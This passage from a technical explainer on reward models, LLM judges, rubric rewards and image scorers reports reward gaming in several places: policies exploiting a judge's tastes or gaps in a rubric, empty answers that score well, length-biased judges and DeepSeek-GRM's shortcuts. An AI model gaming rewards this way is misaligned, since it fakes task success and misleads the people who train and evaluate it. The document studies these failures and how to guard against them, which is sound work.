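$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.4} + e^{-0.5}} = 0.613$$

and the chance that the second then beats the third is σ(0.9) = 0.711. The probability of the whole ranking is 0.613 × 0.711 = 0.436, which gives a loss of 0.83. With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Starling, an early open chat model, used a reward model trained this way. It suits data in which labellers really ranked every answer, but according to Lambert none of the modified losses has become standard practice.

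### Ratings instead of comparisons

A scorer can also learn from ratings of single answers. In regression, the model predicts the rating, and the loss is the squared error. If people rated an answer 3 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.8² = 0.64. Scores learned this way have a fixed meaning. On the scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can keep every answer that scores above 3, whatever its prompt.

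Researchers had struggled to tell whether training on ratings or on comparisons works better, because the datasets with each kind of label contained different prompts and answers. The Nvidia researchers collected both kinds of label for the same answers, since converting ratings into comparisons had worked poorly in their early experiments. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

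Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label, using 6,766 pairs for the comparisons. They tested the resulting scorers on RewardBench, which checks whether a scorer gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
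| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons are practically tied. With 2,985 benchmark items, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, and the researchers also used the benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to report. Using preference strength seems to have helped, but only with the scaled loss. Combining both kinds of label gave the best result, but neither the standard loss nor the margin loss improved on the regression model when training started from it.

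The five qualities, each scored separately, were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Combining the scores into one requires choosing a weight for each quality. The researchers searched for the best weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but the combined score was still slightly less accurate than helpfulness alone. Separate scores are therefore hard to justify on accuracy. They are more useful when a developer wants to see why an answer scored badly or expects to change the weights later.

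*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a model that learns several base scores and weights them differently for each user. More base scores can capture finer differences in taste, but finding a user's weights then takes more data, and using more than six brought diminishing returns.

For a new project, comparisons that record the strength of each preference are a sensible default, since they work with both the standard and the scaled loss. Ratings are worth adding if the scores will be used to filter data across prompts. The extra training is modest at this scale. On a machine with eight H100 chips, the Bradley-Terry model took about eight hours to train and the regression model about 24.

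### Practical settings

Most developers make only one pass through the data. The loss never reaches zero, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can keep lowering it by widening the gaps between scores, even where the label was arbitrary. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a second pass sharply raised the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs, although the regression model was trained for two passes.

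But one pass over the training data is not always best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained 120 reward models under controlled conditions and tested whether each could pick the right answer from four. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 270,000 pairs. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
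| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second pass improved results by about three points. Two runs listed with the same settings differed by only 0.9 points, so the gain is probably real. At the highest rate, every extra pass made the results worse. A reasonable plan is to start with one pass at a rate of about 0.000003, then try a second while watching the loss on held-out prompts. With 128 pairs per update, one pass over the Nvidia team's data took only 53 updates, so the team saved the model every ten updates.

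The choice of starting model can matter more than any of this. Malik and colleagues' reward models reached 64.9 when built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 when built from the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The starting model's strengths and weaknesses also carry over to the reward model. On maths, reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat one built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

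A scorer's high benchmark score can be misleading, however, if the scorer and the policy come from different lines of models. Malik and colleagues used their scorers to train a policy from Tulu 3, a family of open models that branched off from Llama. The policy's average on a set of tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with decent scorers built from Tulu models, but only to between 54.5 and 56.4 with Llama-based scorers, which had done better on the benchmark. A developer who plans to train a policy should build the scorer from the same line of models.

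### How much data, and how large a model

Returns on extra comparisons diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain why in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a simplified model in which answer quality follows a bell curve and a comparison gives information only about the answers in it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at most they can identify the best of 2M. If the bell curve has standard deviation s, the best of 2M random answers is on average about s√(2 ln(2M)) above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

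To test this prediction, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each scorer then chose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. Each scorer's best gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The trend held when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

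On such a curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. Another gain of the same size would take about 15 million. The exact numbers may not apply to ordinary datasets, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every prompt. Their first 10,000 comparisons covered about 34 prompts, while the same number in a typical preference dataset would cover thousands.

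At the other extreme, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in a single pass, and the benefit depended on what they tested:

- On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point, more data steadily helped models of every size.
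- On questions with known answers, such as maths and code, more data helped the 72-billion-parameter model on every test, the 7-billion one on only some, and the 1.5-billion one on none.
- On tests of what people or AI judges like, more data did not help at any size.

Answer length explains part of the last result. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more data, the 57% figure rose while the 82% figure held steady. As the models relied less on length, they agreed less with judges who favour long answers.

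Votes can also make up for a shortage of labels. *WorldPM* compared 72-billion-parameter scorers that did and didn't start from the forum-trained model. With about 7,000 further pairs, the forum training raised accuracy on a set of coding questions from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000 further pairs, the forum training raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added three or four points. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that larger models did better, but that performance converged across sizes as the data grew. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of scalar reward models, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. An 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on checked labels, as in Skywork-Reward-V2,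 has beaten an older one with 70 billion. It makes sense to correct the labels first and use a larger model when judging the answers takes knowledge that the smaller one lacks.

Language models that write out a verdict seem to gain more reliably from size. *RM-R1* found clear improvements from 7 to 32 billion parameters in reward models that reason before judging. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that, for judges that give only a verdict, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy trained on the judge. A policy with that advantage would win about 69% of comparisons against the policy trained on the smaller judge.

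## Language models as judges: written reasoning and rubrics

A language model can judge outputs by writing its verdict as text, without the extra layer that would make it a scalar reward model. It reads the prompt and one or more outputs, often writes some reasoning, and then writes a verdict, which may be a choice between two outputs or a score for each.

### Prompted judges and trained ones

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model given grading instructions, a set-up called LLM-as-a-judge. It needs no preference data, and a developer can change what it looks for by editing the instructions. Developers can also adjust the model's weights so that its verdicts match known preferences, which makes it a trained generative reward model.

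Training usually makes a judge more accurate. In *RM-R1*, it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on RewardBench from 85.8 to 91.4. But the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on RM-Bench but fell from 67.2% to 64.0% on PPE Correctness, a set of problems with checkable answers. It therefore makes sense to test a prompted model without this training first, since it may be good enough.

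### From a verdict to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each output, but a comparison only identifies which of two outputs is better. One solution is to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens. In the usual version, described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares each new output with a reference output from the current policy, and the reward is the probability of the word that names the new output as better.

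Using the probability of the judge's verdict as a reward works badly when the judge reasons first. Once it has written that A is more accurate and better organised, the probability of the verdict "A" is close to 1, whether A is slightly or far better. GRPO makes this worse. If eight outputs all get rewards between 0.998 and 0.999, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those meaningless differences as large as real ones. Removing the reasoning keeps the probabilities more varied, but it also removes the judge's main advantage.

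Another solution is to run the judge several times with some randomness. If it prefers A in six of eight runs, A's reward is 0.75. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10 instead, the reward can be the sum of the scores. Two answers that both get 7 in the first run might total 30 (7, 8, 7, 8) and 29 (7, 7, 8, 7) after four runs. The extra runs break the tie and average out random errors, but they don't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

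Wang and colleagues instead use only the judge's rankings. In one version, the judge compares a policy's outputs with each other, and an output's reward is its number of wins. In the other, the judge compares each output with a fixed set of answers to the same prompt, called anchors, which the reference model wrote before training. An output that beats six of eight anchors gets a reward of 6 times a constant. For 16 outputs, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments, while comparing each output with four anchors takes 64. Using anchors takes fewer judgments only if there are fewer than about half as many anchors as outputs.

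A language model's comparisons between outputs can form circles, as human preferences can, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. One remedy is to run each comparison several times and settle the pairs with the most lopsided votes first. Later pairs then have to fit the order already fixed.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each kind of reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, the chat test with an AI judge.

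| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
| --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 |
| Judge, probability of the verdict word | 35.8 |
| Judge, wins against the policy's other outputs | 38.7 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 |

The judge in each of the last four rows was trained on the same data, so the gain from 35.8 to 39.4 comes from how the researchers turned verdicts into rewards. The comparison with the scalar model is less fair, because the judge also learned from the labellers' written reasons. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 were no better and sometimes slightly worse. Anchors also stop helping if the policy improves until its outputs beat every anchor, because the outputs then all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

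### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each prompt, it writes a set of principles, critiques the outputs against them and scores each output from 1 to 10. It can score one output or several in the same format, whereas a judge that only picks winners needs at least two to compare.

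Training has two stages. In the first, an existing model judges each example three times. The researchers discard judgments that give the wrong answer, along with examples that the model gets right all three times, since training on those would add little. For some examples, they also tell the model which output is best and ask for a judgment that agrees. DeepSeek-GRM learns to imitate the remaining judgments. The hints let the researchers keep examples that are too hard for the model, but they noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting judgments, especially on reasoning tasks.

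The second stage trains the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes four judgments per example, and each gets a reward of 1 if its highest score goes to the output labelled best, or −1 otherwise. For a single output, the score has to match the label. The reward is therefore verifiable, with the preference label as the known answer. Nobody has to label the principles or critiques, which improve only insofar as they lead to correct verdicts. A fairly strong drift penalty was important, because with a weak one the judge did well on some kinds of task and collapsed on others.

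The researchers also trained a small helper model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. Of 32 judgments of the same outputs, it discards the half that look least reliable, and the rest are combined by voting. The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model built from the same Gemma model and compatible data. The overall score averages four sets of tests, including PPE Correctness.

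| Scorer | Overall | PPE Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, worst half discarded | 72.8 | 63.2 |

Written reasoning made the scorer better overall but worse at recognising correct answers to checkable problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model picks up hidden features of correct solutions, while the judge has to examine the solution explicitly and isn't good enough at it. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the right answer to each problem, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6, so it helps to show the judge a reference answer when one exists.

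Eight votes score 70.6, only 0.7 points above the single judgment in the table. That judgment always uses the most probable next token, whereas votes need randomness. One random judgment scores only 67.9, so eight votes gain 2.7 points over it. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM also matched a 671-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench (88.5 against 88.4). But the larger judge had much less training on judging and no reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that extra votes can generally replace a larger model.

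The principles seem to matter. Without them, the overall score for a single judgment fell from 69.9 to 67.5. But asking a model to write its own principles may not help. GPT-4o scored 76.1 on the hard chat questions in RewardBench without principles and 75.9 with its own. It scored 77.8 when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, but they used the test's own labels to choose those, so the gain is larger than a user could expect.

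### How RM-R1 learns to judge

*RM-R1* describes a family of judges that pick the better of two outputs. Each judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning, which includes maths and code. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and compares the outputs against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks the outputs against its solution.

The researchers first trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 judgments from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the judgments, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the wrong ones after being shown the correct verdict. The researchers then trained RM-R1 with reinforcement learning on 64,000 examples, using the same rewards of 1 and −1 as for DeepSeek-GRM.

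The two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 averaged 81.2 and 81.5 over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, with 95.1 against 91.4 and 90.9. RM-R1's lead came mostly from RM-Bench, where one version scored 83.9 and the scalar model 70.9. RM-Bench includes many maths and code problems, so a judge that works out the solution has an advantage.

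Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on RewardBench, raising the prompted model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding rubrics raised it to 90.1, sorting tasks into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8, and first training the model to imitate stronger models raised it to 91.4. Each of these last three gains is close to what chance could produce on a test of that size. The evidence that written reasoning itself helps is stronger. With the same training data, a model trained to write out its reasoning averaged 81.2 over the three benchmarks, while one trained to give only the verdict averaged 77.4.

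Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers raised the limit on RM-R1's judgments from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length but has no special training as a judge. On a sample of 300 RewardBench questions it scored 84.9, about the same as a 236-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, which scored 85.3 on the full test. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on reasoning questions (95.6 against 84.3) but much worse on safety questions (73.3 against 87.8). Long reasoning seems to help when the judge has a problem to work out.

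In one of *RM-R1*'s examples, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage preferred the first list because it was relevant, long and clearly organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly chose the second list, partly on the grounds that vision loss is not typical of the disease. That reason was wrong, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication. A reward that checks only the verdict would still have scored this judgment as fully correct.

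### Joining written reasoning to a scalar score

Written scores, such as 7, are coarser than those of a scalar model, which can output 7.13. Lee and colleagues combine the two approaches in LatentRM. One language model writes criteria, an evaluation of each output and a score for each. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first with a scalar layer, reads the outputs and everything the first model wrote. It converts the vector just before each written score into a new score, which can override the written one.

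The scalar part trains on the preference labels with the Plackett-Luce loss. The reward for the writing part is the log probability that the scalar part gives to the correct ranking. Suppose two pieces of reasoning about the same pair both lead to the right winner, one with a score gap of 2 and the other with a gap of 0.5. Their rewards are ln σ(2) = −0.13 and ln σ(0.5) = −0.47. The average is −0.30, so training reinforces the first and discourages the second. Under RM-R1's reward, both would get 1, so training would not favor either one.

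Lee and colleagues compared four scorers built from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same data. The "separate rewards" version has both a writer and a scalar part, but the writer is rewarded for the ranking its written scores produce rather than for helping the scalar part.

| Scorer | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 64.0 |
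| Both parts, separate rewards | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Nearly all of the gain on PPE Correctness comes from giving a scalar layer the reasoning as input. The new reward adds 0.2 points on PPE Correctness and 1.1 on RM-Bench, but each scorer was trained only once, so those differences could be due to chance.

The researchers also used each scorer to train a policy. When another AI judge compared the results, the LatentRM policy won 58.5% of the time against the scalar model's policy, but only 51.5% against the generative judge's policy. With about 1,000 prompts, the second result is within the margin of error. Some reasoning judges have produced worse policies despite being more accurate.

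### Scoring with a rubric

A judge that writes its own criteria may choose different ones each time. A rubric fixes them in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of criteria, each with a weight. If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

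The rubric weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes the answer should avoid.

Suppose someone asks, "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more?" A policy generates this answer: "Not yet. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Drink some water and rest. A cold and flu sachet may help while you wait."

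| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 1.0 | Yes |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care, such as a stiff neck | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests water or rest | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting other products that may contain paracetamol | 0.9 | No |

The answer earns 2.3 of 3.9 points, a score of 0.59. Many cold and flu sachets contain paracetamol, so the last sentence could lead to an overdose. Without that sentence the answer would score 0.82, so the dangerous advice lowers the score by only 0.23.

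HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts points for a mistake and divides by the positive points alone, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With the same weights, the answer would score (2.3 − 0.9)/3.0, or 0.47, and removing the sachet would raise that to 0.77. An empty answer such as "I can't help with that" earns 0.23 under the first formula, because it avoids the pitfall, but 0 under HealthBench's. When one mistake should fail an answer regardless of the rest of its content, neither formula is enough, and the developer should set the score to 0 if the judge finds that mistake.

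Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than adding up fixed weights. The judge can treat the sachet as more serious than its weight implies, but nobody can check how it reached its rating.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. In every row of this table, the judge gave a single rating.

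| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gives about two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the best one. Turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2 points, and the physicians' rubrics were no better than the language model's. But HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, so this kind of training closely matches the test. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model was also the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could score higher by learning which answers that model tends to rate highly. Outside HealthBench, a policy trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better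 on hard multiple-choice questions than one trained on plain ratings.

Using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, did worse than using rubrics for individual prompts. A general list can't include details specific to one prompt, such as the four-hour wait or the sachet.

### Where rubrics come from

Experts write good rubrics, but their time is expensive and each rubric covers only one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a judge could check it without specialist knowledge. For example, a criterion should say "gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours" rather than "gives the right maximum dose", which the judge could check only by already knowing the dose.

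Developers who have preference pairs but no reference answers can use the pairs to generate rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and ask what distinguishes the two answers. The model writes a rubric of hard rules, which come from explicit requests such as a word limit, and principles, which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers drop the rubric if the verdict disagrees with the preference label.

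This check is weak when there are only two answers. A useless rubric passes half the time if the model is guessing, and a rubric that rewards length passes whenever the preferred answer is longer. The check does remove rubrics that favor the rejected answer.

The surviving rubrics are used to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that uses it to pick the better answer. The pair averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks, or 73.0 with five votes. The same Qwen model with no extra training, prompted to do both jobs, averaged 57.7, and a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 61.7.

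The OpenRubrics model's advantage over RM-R1 depends on the tests. Half of the ten scores in that average measure whether an answer follows instructions, which suits a method that extracts hard rules. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported averages on RewardBench and RM-Bench of 76.3 for the OpenRubrics model and 77.7 for RM-R1. Rubrics from preference pairs make the most sense for prompts with many explicit requirements.

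### Failures of judges, and what to do about them

A judge may favour an answer because it comes first or last. Suppose it picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 70%. If the two orders produce different winners, the developer can record a tie. DeepSeek-GRM's developers shuffle the answers before each vote, which spreads the effect of position across the answers without requiring extra judgments.

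Judges can also prefer writing that resembles their own, as GPT-4 did when it labelled preference data. This is a particular problem when the judge and the policy are the same model, because training then strengthens the model's existing habits. Using a judge from another developer or averaging judges from several model families helps. Neither removes biases that most language models share, so someone still needs to compare a sample of verdicts with human ones.

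A judge can give high marks to an answer that has the form of a good response but none of the content. Such an answer might restate the question, promise a careful step-by-step solution and stop. A rubric that mostly lists pitfalls makes this more likely, since an answer that says nothing makes few mistakes. Developers can withhold credit for avoiding pitfalls until the answer meets the essential criteria, and require the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion. They should also include blank and formulaic answers, labelled as bad, in the judge's training data.

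Some judges reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a judge can learn to pick the longer one and then write plausible criteria to justify the choice. Chen and colleagues train their judge to first list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. When preparing training examples, they show the model that writes the rubric only the prompt and the list of differences, so it has less chance to tailor the criteria to a preferred answer.

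During reinforcement learning, the judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict, the reward measures how closely the judge's stated differences and criteria match a checked list. If the list has four items and the judge's reasoning matches two of them perfectly, the reward is 0.5. Each claim can match only one item, and extra claims don't count, which stops the judge from listing dozens of differences so that some match by chance.

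The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can ignore style. *RM-R1* lists an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork that scored higher on RewardBench (92.5) and lower on RM-Bench (70.1). The Skywork model's average is slightly higher, although Chen and colleagues say the new judge surpasses all open reward models.

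Finally, the rubric may leave something out. The paracetamol rubric has no criterion for brevity or for avoiding invented facts about other drugs. A policy can add five paragraphs of doubtful advice without losing points, and it gains 0.7 points if one of them mentions a stiff neck. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer.

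Criteria that reward leaving something out reduce the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the same patterns on HealthBench as on another set of rubrics, but weaker. About 22.5% of HealthBench's criteria reward the absence of something, compared with 8.6% in the other set. Developers can also revise rubrics during training. *Rubricon* (2026) describes methods that pool criteria from several models, look for what separates two strong answers, or generate answers designed to exploit the current criteria. Someone should regularly read the highest-scoring answers, where a missing criterion is most likely to show.

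### What a judgment costs

A scalar model reads the prompt and answer once and gives a number. A judge of the same size also writes out its reasoning. If the prompt and answer have 400 tokens and the judgment has 1,000, the judge needs about 3.5 times as much computation as the scalar model, since each token takes roughly the same amount. With eight votes, it writes 8,000 tokens and needs about 21 times as much. The difference in waiting time is even larger, because a chip can process all 400 input tokens in parallel but has to generate the judgment one token at a time.

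Rubrics can multiply the number of judgments each prompt needs. If the judge checks ten criteria separately for each of 16 answers, it makes 160 judgments, compared with 16 if it gives each answer a single rating with the whole rubric in view. Writing the rubric adds little work over a long training run, since the developer can reuse it whenever the prompt comes up. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved small judges more than large ones, so a good rubric may allow the developer to use a smaller judge.

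Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required by judges like theirs hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning. A judge's votes can run in parallel, so eight take little longer than one. *RM-R1* proposes letting the policy write its next batch of outputs while the judge scores the last one. If writing takes 60 seconds and judging takes 50, each round then takes 60 seconds instead of 110. This saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, and the policy writes each batch before learning from the previous one.

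A developer can also avoid running the judge on every output by training a scalar model on its verdicts, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness scorer. The scalar model can't write a new rubric for an unusual prompt, and it inherits the judge's mistakes, but it is often the sensible choice for a large training run on familiar kinds of prompt. Direct judging is easier to justify when there are fewer outputs to score, the criteria change often, or the judge has to work through a problem to determine which answer is right.

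## Scoring images, video and sound

The losses, judges and rubrics developed for text also work for images, but a picture can fail in several unrelated ways. The scorer has to assess whether the picture matches the prompt, whether it is well made, and whether people like it. For example, an attractive picture of three apples fails a prompt for two.

People weigh these qualities unevenly. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 raters compared pairs of images on six qualities and then overall. The overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from visual glitches, but not with whether the requested objects were there. Perhaps both images usually contained the objects, so raters chose between them on the other qualities. A scorer trained on overall choices may therefore learn little about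 checking images against the prompt.

### Scores for match and for beauty

The oldest approach still in wide use needs no preference data. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. CLIP similarity, or CLIPScore, is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector u and the prompt's vector v:

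$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If the vectors were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers.

A single vector for a whole caption records which things are mentioned better than it records how they are arranged. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave scoring models a photograph and two captions that placed an object in different positions. CLIP scored the correct caption higher 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

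An aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector and predicts how highly people would rate the image's appearance. It doesn't receive the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong subject still scores highly.

Question-answering scores check more directly whether an image matches its prompt. VQAScore gives a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) the image and the question "Does this figure show {prompt}?", then uses the probability of "yes" as the score. It got 84.6% on the same test of position. Developers often have a language model split long prompts into yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share of questions that the image passes.

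Suppose the prompt is "two green apples to the left of a blue jug, plain white background". Image A matches the prompt but has flat lighting. Image B has soft window light and rich colour, but it shows three apples on a wooden table. The checklist has seven questions: are there apples, are there exactly two, are they green, is there a jug, is it blue, are the apples to its left, and is the background plain white? Image B fails two of them, the number of apples and the background.

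| Image | Match | Aesthetic score, 1 to 10 | Plain sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5.2 | 6.20 |
| B | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6.6 | 7.31 |

The two scores rank the images in opposite orders, and B has the higher plain sum only because the aesthetic scale is wider. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across many images, say 0.12 for match and 0.7 for aesthetics, puts them on a common scale. Image A then leads by 2.4 on match and trails by 2.0 on aesthetics, so it scores higher overall with equal weights. It stays ahead as long as match has more than about 46% of the weight.

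But if training raises B's aesthetic score to 7.2, its lead on aesthetics grows to 2.9 and B wins, even though it still shows three apples. Any weighted sum lets a policy make up for a wrong picture with a prettier one. If the number of apples is essential, the developer has to withhold the aesthetic reward until the picture shows the right number.

### Scorers trained on human choices

Another option is to learn the balance from people's choices. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023, were trained on pairs of images in which people had marked the one they preferred. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network similar to CLIP, and used 137,000 pairs labelled by annotators. PickScore starts from CLIP and used Pick-a-Pic, a set of 584,000 pairs in which people using an image generator picked the result they preferred. HPSv2 also starts from CLIP and used 798,000 pairs.

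For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected a more reliable set of 1.17 million comparisons and replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair. The set also includes choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made among images they had generated.

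HPSv3 also changed the loss. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, and the probability that one image wins is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both score distributions. If the means differ by 2 and neither score has any spread, the higher-scoring image has an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the chance falls to about 82%, so the model can predict a less certain outcome without moving the means closer together. This change raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, but on HPSv3's own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

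The table combines results from Ma and colleagues with those from Su and colleagues. The first two columns give the share of pairs on which the scorer agreed with people, and the last two give the share on which it picked the correct caption for a picture. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Scorer | ImageReward's test pairs | HPSv3's test pairs | Position | Counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
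| CLIP | 57.1 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 59.9 | not tested | not tested |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | not tested | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 58.6 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |

HPSv3 leads in the second column partly because the test pairs there resemble its training data. On ImageReward's pairs, it beats HPSv2 by only about a point. The larger starting model accounts for most of the improvement on HPSv3's own test set. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new data, it reached only 63.5%, and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%.

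All these scorers are better at ranking generators than at judging single pairs, because errors partly cancel out over thousands of pictures. HPSv3's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking, compared with 0.76 for the aesthetic predictor and 0.30 for CLIP. The scores are therefore more reliable for choosing between two generators than for picking the best of four pictures.

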